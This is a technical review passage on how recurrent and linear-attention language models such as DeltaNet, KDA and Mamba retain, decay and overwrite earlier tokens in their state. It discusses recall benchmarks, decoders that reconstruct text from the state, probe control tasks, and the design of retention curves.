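Artificial tasks don't show how much weak recall matters for ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a transformer and four recurrent models of about 340 million parameters on the same 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. The recurrent models were DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Gated Linear Attention and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Gated Linear Attention decays its state but otherwise only adds to it. KDA is related to Gated DeltaNet but has separate decay factors for different parts of the state.

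Following *Zoology*, they looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that occurred twice in the same text and were rare enough that the model was unlikely to have memorised them during training. If an unusual surname follows a first name early in a document, a model that remembers the pair can predict the surname when the first name appears again. The second tokens of these pairs made up only 1.7 per cent of the test text.

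The table shows by how much the loss of two of the recurrent models exceeded the transformer's. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct token.

| Tokens to predict | Number of tokens | DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All except repeated rare pairs | 15,712,918 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Repeated rare pairs | 273,070 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Repeated after 1–511 tokens | 226,922 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
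| Repeated after 512 tokens or more | 46,148 | +0.46 | +0.33 |

An extra loss of 0.46 means DeltaNet gave the correct token about 63 per cent of the probability the transformer gave it, on a geometric average. These distant repeats make up 0.3 per cent of the text, so even a large deficit on them hardly changes a model's average loss. KDA predicted the rest of the text slightly better than the transformer.

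The gap between recurrent models and the transformer depends on the token before a repeated word as well as on the distance back to its first mention. Lindqvist and Orvieto examined rare single tokens that appeared a second time at least 512 tokens after the first. The recurrent models' loss exceeded the transformer's by 0.02 to 0.20 when the two mentions followed different tokens, and by 0.52 to 0.85 when they followed the same token. All the models predicted better when the preceding token matched, but the transformer improved much more. The recurrent models are thus weak mainly at looking up an exact match from far back, which a phone-book request requires.

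### Capacity that ordinary training does not use

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that one-layer models trained for recall learned to recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The number of parameters and the division of the state into heads made little difference. Half the vocabulary served as values, so each value carried 12 bits, and the models recovered a little under 0.4 bits per number in the state. This is far below the 16 bits assumed in the counting bound for the 8-billion-parameter model, and also below the more conservative assumption of one bit.

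A fixed-size state can still recall a great deal. A single layer from one of the language models has a state of 131,072 numbers, and a DeltaNet layer of that size recalled 3,442 out of 4,096 pairs after training on MQAR. Its eight heads have keys of 128 numbers, so together they could return only 1,024 values without interference. Evidently the model can pick the right value despite a lot of noise. At a similar ratio, one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model could return about 29,000 single-token values. That estimate extrapolates from other designs and from training on this one task, but it is far more than the 200 entries in a phone book of that size.

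Ordinary training left most of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the pretrained DeltaNet model a 2,048-token passage followed by a second copy, and had it predict each token of the copy from the correct preceding tokens. DeltaNet predicted 56 per cent of the tokens correctly, compared with 95.4 per cent for the transformer. With a 4,096-token passage, DeltaNet scored about 50 per cent, no better than without seeing the passage first.

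Training the same model on copying then raised its accuracy at 4,096 tokens to 99.8 per cent, and further training on longer passages brought it to 98 per cent at 16,384 tokens. However, its accuracy on ordinary text with no earlier copy to draw on fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

A milder change to training worked better for general use. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within each text and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context than with a short one. All four recurrent models then matched the normally trained transformer on distant repeats of rare pairs. Their accuracy at extracting details from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points on average, but their predictions of other text got slightly worse.

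But the transformer also benefits from this training. With normal training, it averaged 52.1 per cent on the two extraction benchmarks, and KDA averaged 21.0. With the modified training, they averaged 65.4 and 39.1, so the gap shrank from 31 points to 26. Better training can thus make a recurrent model recall much more, but in this comparison most of the transformer's lead remained.

### What an answer can show

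A correct answer is evidence of retention only if the model couldn't have produced it from its weights or by guessing. Lindqvist and Orvieto checked this on questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with supporting documents. Without the document, KDA still answered 15.1 per cent correctly. They then replaced every occurrence of the answer in each document with random words, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie". KDA gave the substitute in 14.4 per cent of cases and the original answer in 14.6 per cent.

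Boesch and Wee used a similar control for artificial tasks. They reassigned the values to different keys and counted how often a trained model still gave the old value. A model that reads the pairs from the text should give the old value no more often than chance, and this was true of the accurate models.

The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in ten billion. A purely recurrent model can store a number from far back in the text only in its state, so if it prints John Doe's number correctly, the state must have kept the number and the model must have used it. A hybrid model could have retrieved the number from its KV cache instead. If the request came before the phone book, a correct answer shows only that the state kept this one number.

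A wrong answer is much less informative, because weak writing to the state, decay, overwriting and a failed read-out all explain it equally well. Scoring only whole answers can also hide how much the model still retrieves. For example, if a model has a 92 per cent chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit number right, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right only 43 per cent of the time.

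Retraining the model doesn't show which failure occurred. DeltaNet copies almost perfectly after further training, so its state must be large enough for the passage. But that training changed both how the model writes to its state and how it reads from it, so the original model's state may never have held the passage.

Changing the prompt can reveal more about what the state retains. In the test with substituted answers, Lindqvist and Orvieto also replaced the question with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. KDA gave the substitute in 60.3 per cent of cases with this prompt, compared with 14.4 per cent with the question. The document came before the prompt in both versions, so the state at the end of the document was the same. In at least 45.9 per cent of cases, therefore, the state still held an answer that the model failed to give when asked the question. When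 the model fails on both prompts, all four explanations remain possible.

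## Decay and overwriting as computed from the update rule

The update rule shows decay and overwriting more directly than test scores do. Anyone with the model's weights can run the model on a text, record the decay factors and keys at every token, and calculate from the rule how much of each earlier write remains.

### The weight of an earlier token

Let W_t be the table of numbers that a Mamba-2 head adds to its state at token t. If the state starts empty, the update S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + W_t gives, after three tokens,

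S_3 = W_3 + α_3 W_2 + α_3 α_2 W_1.

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by its own decay factor. The weight of token j in the state at token t is therefore the product of the decay factors since the write:

weight = α_(j+1) × α_(j+2) × ... × α_t.

The product leaves out α_j because the head applies that factor to the old state before adding W_j.

If every token has the same factor α, the weight after n tokens is αⁿ, and it halves every ln 0.5 / ln α tokens.

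| Decay factor | Half-life in tokens | Weight after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 8,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In a real model the factors vary from token to token. Since α_t = exp(Δ_t A), their product is exp(A × (Δ_(j+1) + ... + Δ_t)). The weight therefore depends only on A and the sum of the selection gates since the write. A single token with a large gate can erase as much as hundreds of tokens with small gates, since one factor of 0.01 shrinks the state as much as 458 factors of 0.99.

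At each step, a Mamba-2 head multiplies every entry in its state by the same decay factor, which is at most 1, so an earlier token never has a larger decay weight than a later one. The earlier token can still contribute more to the state if its initial write was larger.

### A bound on a token's influence

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that a token's influence on a layer's output falls at least exponentially with distance. They measure influence by the derivative ∂y_t/∂x_s, the rate at which the output at token t changes with the input at an earlier token s.

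The layer computes its coefficients from the current token alone, so a change at token s directly affects only that token's write and decay factor. Both effects reach token t through the state, and the decay at each token in between shrinks them. If A_max is the largest decay factor in the layer, the change's influence at token t is at most a constant times A_max^(t−s).

This is an upper bound, and how much it restricts a model depends on A_max. If A_max is 0.99, almost none of the original influence can remain after 8,000 tokens, but if it is 0.9999, up to 45 per cent can. The theorem also covers Mamba's input-dependent gates, although Wang and colleagues note that these can bring A_max closer to 1.

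Their measurements show that influence falls with distance in trained models. They plotted the logarithm of influence against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found roughly straight downward lines, both before and during training. They also hid a false statement at different places in long documents and asked Mamba-Codestral-7B to retrieve it. The model did better when the statement was near the end, while position made little difference to Mistral-7B, a transformer.

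The same bias appeared when models classified small images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, but noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66 per cent. The transformer was more sensitive to noise in the first 32 pixels.

### Heads that hardly forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, calculated the decay products in Mamba-2 and found the opposite problem. In three of the first eight heads of layer 38, the first token still had a weight above 0.997 after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, its half-life would be about 1.8 million tokens. (Their printed formula starts every product at the first token, which would give all tokens the same weight. The product has to start just after the write.)

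The models were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest retrieved a five-digit passkey almost perfectly from texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens, they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was close to the end. Decay is an unlikely explanation, because a recent passkey has had little time to fade. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models retain too many earlier tokens, which interfere with recent ones.

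They tested this by making the models forget more, without retraining. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75, so no token's half-life could exceed 6,931 tokens. The other took the state from r tokens ago, multiplied it by the decay since then and subtracted it from the current state. Because the state is a weighted sum, this leaves only the last r writes. In deeper layers, those writes may still carry information from older text.

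Both methods improved predictions on long texts, though the first made them worse on short ones. This supports the interference explanation but doesn't prove it. In some heads, a few channels of the state grew far beyond their usual range once the text exceeded the training length. Both methods may have helped by bringing those values back within a range the later layers could handle.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model learns to forget only if its training texts overfill its state. When they trained a model on 512-token texts, early versions could still find recent passkeys in longer texts. With more training, the model improved on short texts but got worse on long ones. Across several model sizes, the training length needed for stable predictions on million-token texts grew linearly with state size.

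### Why both findings can hold

Over 8,000 tokens, a weight with a half-life of 1.8 million tokens falls too little to notice, but the decay is still exponential, so the three heads in layer 38 satisfy the recency theorem. The theorem sets no minimum rate of decay that applies to all models, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that models rapidly forget distant tokens.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the first write remained in particular heads of Mamba-2, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a token's effect on the output of Mamba. That effect also depends on the read-out, so a token that a head keeps may have little effect if later queries rarely retrieve it.

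Mamba can also keep a token in some numbers of a channel's state while losing it in others, because each number has its own value of A. Wang and colleagues note that A is initialized to negative integers. If the gates since a write add up to 0.5, a number with A = −1 keeps 61 per cent of the write, while one with A = −8 keeps 2 per cent.

### Gates that counteract decay

*Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) shows that Mamba's input-dependent layer can counteract memory decay. Judging from the update rule, it could do this by giving filler tokens small gates. Suppose A = −1 and a token is followed by 1,000 filler tokens with gates of 0.0001 and 20 important ones with gates of 0.1. The gates add up to 2.1, so the earlier token keeps a weight of 0.12. If all 1,020 tokens had gates of 0.1, its weight would be about 10⁻⁴⁴.

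The number of tokens since a write is a poor guide to how much of it has faded. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) attributes Mamba's better recall of late items to their having gone through fewer decay steps. From tests with varying numbers of distracting tokens, it concludes that this advantage is not an absolute feature of the architecture.

### Why some decay helps retrieval

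If a state never decays, every irrelevant item it has stored continues to interfere. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, prove what this means for a simplified one-head model with random keys of d numbers, each paired with a label of +1 or −1. Without decay, the probability of retrieving the wrong label from among N pairs is approximately

Φ(−√(d / (N − 1))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With d = 128, the error is 2 per cent for 33 pairs and 16 per cent for 129. For 12,801 pairs it is 46 per cent, close to guessing.

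If each step multiplies the state by exp(−1/τ), a pair keeps 37 per cent of its weight after τ steps. The squared weights of all the earlier pairs then add up to about τ/2, so the noise variance is about τ/(2d) and does not grow with N.

With d = 128 and τ = 16, the typical size of the noise is a quarter. A pair from 11 steps back has a weight of one half, twice the noise, so the model retrieves its label with an error of about 2 per cent. A pair from 22 steps back is no stronger than the noise, and one from 100 steps back is practically lost. Tong and colleagues prove more generally that the greatest distance at which retrieval works grows in proportion to τ log(d/τ) in long texts when τ is much smaller than d.

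This model therefore needs some decay to retrieve even recent items from a very long text, but that decay makes distant items impossible to retrieve. The proof assumes the same decay at every step. A model with input-dependent gates could do better by barely writing irrelevant items to its state.

For short contexts, Tong and colleagues find that training works better if decay starts weak. When a distant item has almost faded by the time of the query, training provides little signal that retrieving it would help. The model first learns to rely on associations stored in its weights, and may take a very long time to learn retrieval.

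Larger models show a similar trade-off. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same data and tested them on finding a number in a long text. Gated DeltaNet adds decay to DeltaNet.

| Surrounding text | Length in tokens | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repetitive filler | 8,000 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 30.4% |
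| Essays | 4,000 | 18.6% | 92.2% | 56.2% |

Repetitive filler adds little new information, so a model loses little by keeping it. Decay helped a great deal with essays, which contain many different items that compete with the number.

Yang and colleagues attribute Mamba-2's low score on repetitive filler to decay that is too fast. Chen and colleagues attribute similar failures beyond the training length to too little decay, which could also explain the low score at 8,000 tokens, twice the length on which Yang and colleagues trained. But the score had already fallen from 98.8 to 65.4 per cent between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, within the training length, so excessive decay is more plausible here. The decay products would show directly whether the number had faded from the state.

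Wang and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of weak and strong decay by fixing one decay factor at 1 and another at 0 in each channel's state. On associative recall with 256 pairs, this raised the accuracy of a four-layer Mamba from 34 to 82 per cent. Part of the gain could come from easier training, since Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba's recall depends heavily on the learning rate.

### How much of the state is in use

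A decay product describes one token at a time. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how much of the whole state a layer uses at a given point in a text.

For a fixed text, the layer's output at each token is a weighted sum of its inputs. For any chosen token, these weights can be arranged in a table with a row for every output from that token on and a column for every input before it. The effective state-size at that token is the rank of this table, meaning the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier inputs can affect the later outputs only through the state, so the rank can't exceed the number of entries in the state.

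If the layer stores two numbers under identical keys, every later query retrieves them in the same proportion, so their columns are multiples of each other and together add only one to the rank. In practice, many columns differ only slightly, so Parnichkun and colleagues either ignore differences below a chosen threshold or use a smoother estimate that gives small ones little weight.

In small models trained on associative recall, effective state size per stored pair predicted accuracy better than actual state size per pair. Models with a state size of 8 used almost all of it and became less accurate as the number of pairs grew. With 128 pairs, two designs with decay left much of a larger state unused, while linear attention without decay did not. A low recall score can therefore come from a full state or from one the model has not learned to use.

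In Falcon Mamba 7B, a pretrained language model, effective state-size dropped at tokens that separate passages. We would expect this if the gates clear old content when the subject changes. Parnichkun and colleagues also trained four models of about a billion parameters and found that those with larger drops were better at recalling repeated word pairs. Four models are too few to show that the drops caused the better recall.

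Effective state-size doesn't identify which tokens the state holds. It also depends on the gates and queries of the text that follows, so a different continuation could give a different value for the same state.

### Replacing a stored value

Take again the phone book with two numbers for John Doe. A head stores the first number as (1, 0) and the second as (0, 1), both under the same key of length 1. With a decay factor of 0.9 between the two writes, an additive head like those in Mamba-2 returns

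0.9 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.9, 1).

The superseded number is still 0.9 times as strong as the new one. Decay after the second write shrinks both equally, so this ratio doesn't change. Only decay between the two writes weakens the old number relative to the new one. With a decay factor of 0.999 per token, the writes would have to be 693 tokens apart for the old number to be half as strong as the new one.

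The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues introduced into linear transformers, adds only the difference between the new value v and the value r that the key already returns, multiplied by a write strength β. The key now returns

r + β(v − r) = (1 − β)r + βv.

Without decay, a write strength of 1 gives (0, 1), so the old number is gone. A strength of 0.8 gives (0.2, 0.8), and writing the new number again at the same strength gives (0.04, 0.96).

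*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that writing only the difference between the new value and the value the state returns leaves the state unchanged if the two already match. An additive head would add the repeated number again. In the example, decaying the state once more and then writing the second number again would give (0.81, 1.9).

When β is 1 and the keys are identical, that head's state no longer depends on the old number, so no probe could recover the number from it. This is a rare case in which a calculation can show that information is absent. However, Yang and colleagues define β as strictly below 1, so a small remainder should normally survive. Other heads may also have kept the number.

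The keys may differ too, because the words around John Doe's name affect them. If the two keys overlap by c, then after a full-strength delta write the first key returns 1 − c² times the old number plus c times the new one. At an overlap of 0.95, about 10 per cent of the old number remains. If the second entry belongs to another person whose key overlaps John Doe's by 0.3, the write still removes 9 per cent of John Doe's number and adds 0.3 times the other person's.

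In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) note that Mamba-3, like Mamba-2, adds to its state without subtracting what the key already returns. Their design subtracts it, using separate gates for erasing and writing. In the example, erasing fully and writing at half strength gives (0, 0.5), while erasing at 0.2 and writing at full strength gives (0.8, 1). An investigator therefore needs both gates to work out what happened to the old number.

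### From weights to tokens

A sensitive decoder might still recover a token whose weight is small. At a decay factor of 0.999, a token's weight after 8,000 tokens is about 0.0003, but a 32-bit number near 1 can register changes thousands of times smaller. At 0.99, a contribution that started at 1 becomes too small to register after about 1,600 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, rounding would erase it much sooner.

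A large weight also does not mean that the model can read the token. In the three heads that kept the first token at a weight of 0.997, every later token has at least that weight. If these heads wrote 8,000 tokens equally strongly under random keys of 128 numbers each, the interference from the other tokens would be about eight times as large as any one stored value.

A token's information can also outlast its decay in one layer if another layer writes it again. Suppose a layer stores John Doe's number and retrieves it 500 tokens later. The next layer can write the retrieved value into its own state, where its weight starts again at 1. Normalisation between the layers can restore a faint signal to full size, but it also amplifies the noise.

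This may be why depth helps with long texts. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers and found that deeper ones made better use of 8,192-token contexts. The benefit levelled off, however, and models with 64 or 72 layers did worse. They attribute the improvement to information travelling further through more layers.

A deeper layer's input mixes several tokens, so its decay products apply to positions rather than to single tokens. The first position is an exception because it has no earlier text. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.997 therefore describes the first token itself, but the weight of position 500 in the same layer would not measure how much of token 500 alone remains.

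## Reconstructing the context from the state with trained decoders

A decay product gives the weight of an earlier write but doesn't show whether a decoder could still recover the word from the state. To test this, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained decoders to reconstruct whole texts from Mamba's final state. The texts contained no request to remember anything, so the results concern what the model retains without being prompted to.

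### A second Mamba that writes the text out again

The encoder is a frozen, pretrained Mamba model with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It reads a text of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens. The decoder begins as a copy of the same pretrained model, but its layers start from the encoder's final states instead of empty ones. It then writes out the text in order, taking each token it writes as its next input. Hossain and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each text length, using 282 million tokens from the Pile.

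Lack of space can't explain the errors. The smallest model's state has 589,824 numbers across its 24 layers, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain at most about 4,000 bits.

The decoder also receives the short convolutions' buffers. In the first layer, these hold the last four tokens almost directly, so a good reconstruction of a four-token text is not evidence that the recurrent state retained the text.

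Hossain and colleagues used two scores. The omission rate of a token t compares how often it occurs in the original and in the reconstruction:

omission rate = 1 − (count of t in the reconstruction) / (count of t in the original).

If "42" occurs five times in the originals and three times in the reconstructions, its omission rate is 40 per cent. The formula does not account for where the token appears, so a decoder can lower the rate for "the" by outputting "the" often.

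The other score, ROUGE F1, measures the overlap between the reconstruction and the original text. Precision is the share of the reconstruction that matches the original, recall is the share of the original that the reconstruction reproduces, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If a 300-token reconstruction shares 200 tokens with a 256-token original, precision is 67 per cent, recall is 78 per cent and F1 is about 72 per cent.

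### Which texts and tokens suffered most

For the 130-million-parameter model, F1 on held-out text from the Pile was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better, though the one with 790 million parameters beat the one with 1.4 billion at 64 and 256 tokens. The type of text mattered a great deal at the longest length:

| Text, 256 tokens, 130M model | ROUGE F1 |
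|---|---:|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

In newswire text, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, at 50.8 per cent for the smallest model and 22.7 per cent for the largest. Organisations had the highest rate among named entities, at 35.8 and 12.3 per cent. When the decoder got a number wrong, the typical wrong token had two or three characters and took two edits to correct, so these errors were usually not near misses.

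Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers partly because each one is rare in its training data, the Pile. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times.

The link between a token's rarity and its omission is weaker than those two figures suggest. Punctuation was among the most omitted categories for the largest model, although each distinct punctuation mark occurred 584 times on average, more often than the average verb or adjective. The most omitted tokens also include single letters, small numbers and "and", none of which are rare. Many of these tokens are hard to predict from the words before them, which may matter more than their frequency.

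### Two opposite accounts of position

The paper is inconsistent about whether Mamba forgets more from the beginning or the end of a text. The main text reports a recency effect, in which Mamba forgets tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end. It cites Figure 4 for this, but the figure's caption describes more errors at later positions.

Errors could plausibly concentrate at either end of the text. Decay predicts more errors at the beginning, because the state has had longer to lose those tokens. But the decoder writes the beginning first, and an early mistake can cause more errors later in the text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which compresses texts into vectors for a language model to expand, describes this kind of decoding as brittle to early errors. The design can't separate the two effects because the oldest token is always written first. A second decoder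 trained to write the text backwards could separate them. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is weak evidence for recency.

### What the decoder can guess

The decoder is a language model, so it combines evidence from the state with its own prior for the next word. It can write "of" after "the United States" without any help from the state. It can also omit a word that the state supports. Suppose a text mentions a Mr Thorpe, and the evidence in the state favours "Thorpe" over "Smith" by 20 to 1. If the decoder's prior favours "Smith" by 100 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "Smith". The omission rate then counts "Thorpe" as forgotten, although the state held considerable evidence for it.

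This bias would produce much of the reported pattern even if Mamba stored all tokens equally well. The decoder would reconstruct predictable words more accurately than numbers, unusual names and less common dialects. Hossain and colleagues found higher omission rates for texts the model predicts less well, and they conclude that Mamba stores such texts less well. But the decoder started from the same pretrained weights, so it should also be worse at guessing them.

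In one of their own tests, the decoder made errors that the state can't explain. They gave the encoder a single token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The decoder nearly always wrote the right token, but at every length above four it most often repeated it up to the 300-token limit. Each decoder had trained on texts of only one length, so it could have learned when to stop without information from the state.

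The score of 0.5 on random numbers is also suspiciously low. If the vocabulary has 2,000 number tokens, two unrelated random lists of 256 share about 11 per cent of their tokens by chance. A decoder that recovered only the fact that the text consisted of numbers should therefore score far above 0.5. Perhaps the decoder, which was trained on ordinary text, didn't output lists of numbers at all. ROUGE may also have lowered the score, since it normally compares whole words. Number tokens without spaces between them form one long word, and a single wrong digit makes the whole word a mismatch.

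### Does agreement with earlier findings rule this out?

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors could account for some omissions. They argue that these errors are unlikely to be large enough to invalidate the main results, because the method reproduces earlier findings.

This reply is unconvincing because a weak decoder would produce the same trends. Longer texts give the decoder more chances to make errors, and larger models do better partly because the decoder grows along with the encoder. The third reproduced finding is recency, but the caption reverses its direction. Besides, the earlier findings concerned length, model size and position, so reproducing them can't validate a new claim about which kinds of token the model forgets.

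Successful reconstructions are better evidence than failed ones. A language model with no context would almost never reproduce 85 per cent of a particular 128-token passage, so the final state and buffers must carry much of the text. The numbers that the largest model's decoder recovered are especially informative because a decoder can seldom guess them. The study leaves open how much of the difference in recovery between numbers and other words is due to the state.

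### Counting bits instead of words

Subtracting what the decoder could predict without the state would make the comparison fairer. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) did this in a related setting in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They took a frozen language model and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. They then measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's total loss on the text.

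With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The information gain was about the same, roughly 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, because the model could already predict much of the books' text and the vector had to supply less information per token. These vectors came from optimisation rather than from a model reading the text, so the figures don't measure what a recurrent state retains. But they show how poorly a count of recovered tokens can measure stored information.

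The same calculation works for a single token. Suppose a decoder gives "42" a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the state and 1 in 10 with it. The state has contributed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, although the decoder will probably still write something else. If the state raises the probability of "the" from 0.6 to 0.9, it has contributed only 0.6 bits, but the decoder will write "the" either way. Someone who looked only at the output would therefore conclude that the state had retained "the" and lost "42", even though it contributed more information about "42".

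To apply this to Mamba, an experimenter would need to train a second decoder on the same texts without giving it the state. Both decoders should receive the correct preceding tokens at each step, so that early mistakes don't spread. The decoder without the state has to be as well trained as the other, because otherwise the state's contribution would look larger than it is.

### Control tasks

Hossain and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. The best-known control for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main example was a probe that labels each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity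 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had almost identical scores on the real task despite very different capacities to memorise. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

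This control can't be used unchanged with a probe for earlier tokens. If each word always has the same random label, a probe that can identify the word can learn its label. A high control score would then be evidence that the state retains the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a version of this problem, with its probe scoring 74.5 per cent on a control task. It questions whether a control score reflects only the probe, since the representations may themselves contain what the control task requires.

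*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation and don't resemble the real task, because "love" is always a noun or always a verb in a control task but can be either in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, which also reflects how hard the labels are for the probe to learn.

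For retention, a better control is to shuffle the target words among texts, so that each state is paired with the wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for reasoning steps in transformers, shuffling labels only among states at the same position because success rates differ between positions. A retention study can likewise shuffle only among states at the same distance from the target. The probe should then do no better than chance on new texts. If it does better, information has leaked between the training and test data.

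### Empty states, wrong states and untrained encoders

Training a separate decoder without a state shows what a decoder can write from its knowledge of language alone. Giving the original decoder an empty state is quicker, but that decoder was never trained on one and may write poorly as a result, which would make the real state look more informative than it is.

A mismatched state comes from another text of the same length and type. For a mathematics problem, such a state still gives the decoder information about the type of text, but it provides the wrong numbers. If the decoder recovers "Suppose" equally well from the correct and mismatched states, its success with that word depends on the type of text. If the correct state retains the problem's specific numbers, the decoder should recover them clearly better from that state than from the mismatched one.

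An untrained encoder has the same architecture but random weights, so it has not learned which words are common. If a new decoder trained on its states again reconstructs numbers much less accurately than other words, the encoder's pretraining can't be the cause. The decoder's learned prior would be a likely cause, although words that recur within a text would still have an advantage because the encoder writes them to the state several times.

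Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained a small neural network to identify the word a fixed number of steps away from a given LSTM state. The network did better on states from untrained LSTMs than on states from any trained one. Trained LSTMs gave better results for grammatical labels, so training had improved the representation of grammar while making the exact words harder to decode.

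### Reading the state without training a decoder

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* avoids much of the guessing problem because its lenses come from derivatives of the model, not from training on the words to be recovered. The models read a list of 80 words, and the experimenters counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five at any layer over the last quarter of the list.

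The average was 7.5 words from the list for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. Taking five words from each of 63 layers gives at most 315 different words, and that many random picks from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include less than one word from the list. A different way of decomposing the same lens output found about 18.6 list words in each model. Reading only a few of Mamba-1's layers gave 0.3 words instead of 7.5.

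These counts cover the whole list, so they don't show how recovery changes with distance. Yarden and colleagues' profession probe on the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 does track one word through a prompt, but the prompt tells the model to look for that word.

### How to draw a retention curve

A retention curve plots how well a probe recovers a token against the number of tokens the model has read since. Ordinary text is a poor source of target tokens because a probe can infer them from neighbouring words. For example, if the state has lost "Barack" but kept "Obama", the probe can still predict "Barack".

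The remedy is to choose each text's target at random, with equal probability, from 1,024 single-token words and insert it at a set place. No other part of the text may contain the word or depend on it. Without information about the target, the lowest expected loss a probe can achieve is 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the probe's average loss on new texts is 7 bits at some distance, the state contains at least 3 bits about the target, apart from sampling error. Three bits is equivalent to narrowing 1,024 candidates to 128.

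The experimenter records only the recurrent states, leaving out the convolution buffers, at distances of 8, 16, 32 and so on, up to several thousand tokens. Each distance needs its own probe, trained on the same number of texts. The experimenter should also rescale the numbers in the state separately for each distance, because a probe trained with settings that suit a strong trace can miss a weak one.

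Distance also has to vary independently of the target's position in the text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* reports a U-shaped recall curve, with the worst recall for items in the middle of a sequence. If every target were near the beginning, recall could stay high at long distances because of the targets' position.

Each comparison then gets its own curve:

| Comparison | What it checks |
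|---|---|
| Probe without a state | Whether the rest of the text gives the target away |
| State from another text | Whether success depends on this particular text |
| Targets shuffled at each distance | Whether training and test data overlap |
| Untrained encoder | What the architecture keeps without pretraining |

The first three should stay at zero bits or slightly below. The untrained encoder may well score above zero, and even above the trained model, as in Zhang and Bowman's tests. The token is decodable with that type of probe wherever the main curve is clearly above the first three. If the curve falls to their level, the token may be gone, or the state may hold it in a form the probe can't decode. Adding training texts is a useful check, because if the curve rises with more data, it had not yet reached the probe's limit.

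The same design would test the claim that Mamba forgets numbers. The experimenter would draw the targets from 512 numbers in half the texts and from 512 nouns in the other half, and train a separate probe for each. Both probes would start with 9 bits of uncertainty about the target, and word frequency would not help either probe predict it. Random targets make the text less natural, and Mamba may write a surprising word into its state differently from an expected one. Using sentences where any candidate would fit, such as those that state a price or name a person's employer, would reduce this problem.

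## Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the token

Suppose a probe recovers John Doe's profession from the state thousands of tokens after the model read it, and scores far above every control. It is tempting to conclude that the model remembers the profession and will draw on it when asked. That conclusion rests on four steps:

1. The probe recovers the token from the state, and the controls do not.
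2. The state therefore carries information about the token.
3. The model's read-out extracts that information.
4. What the read-out extracts changes the model's output.

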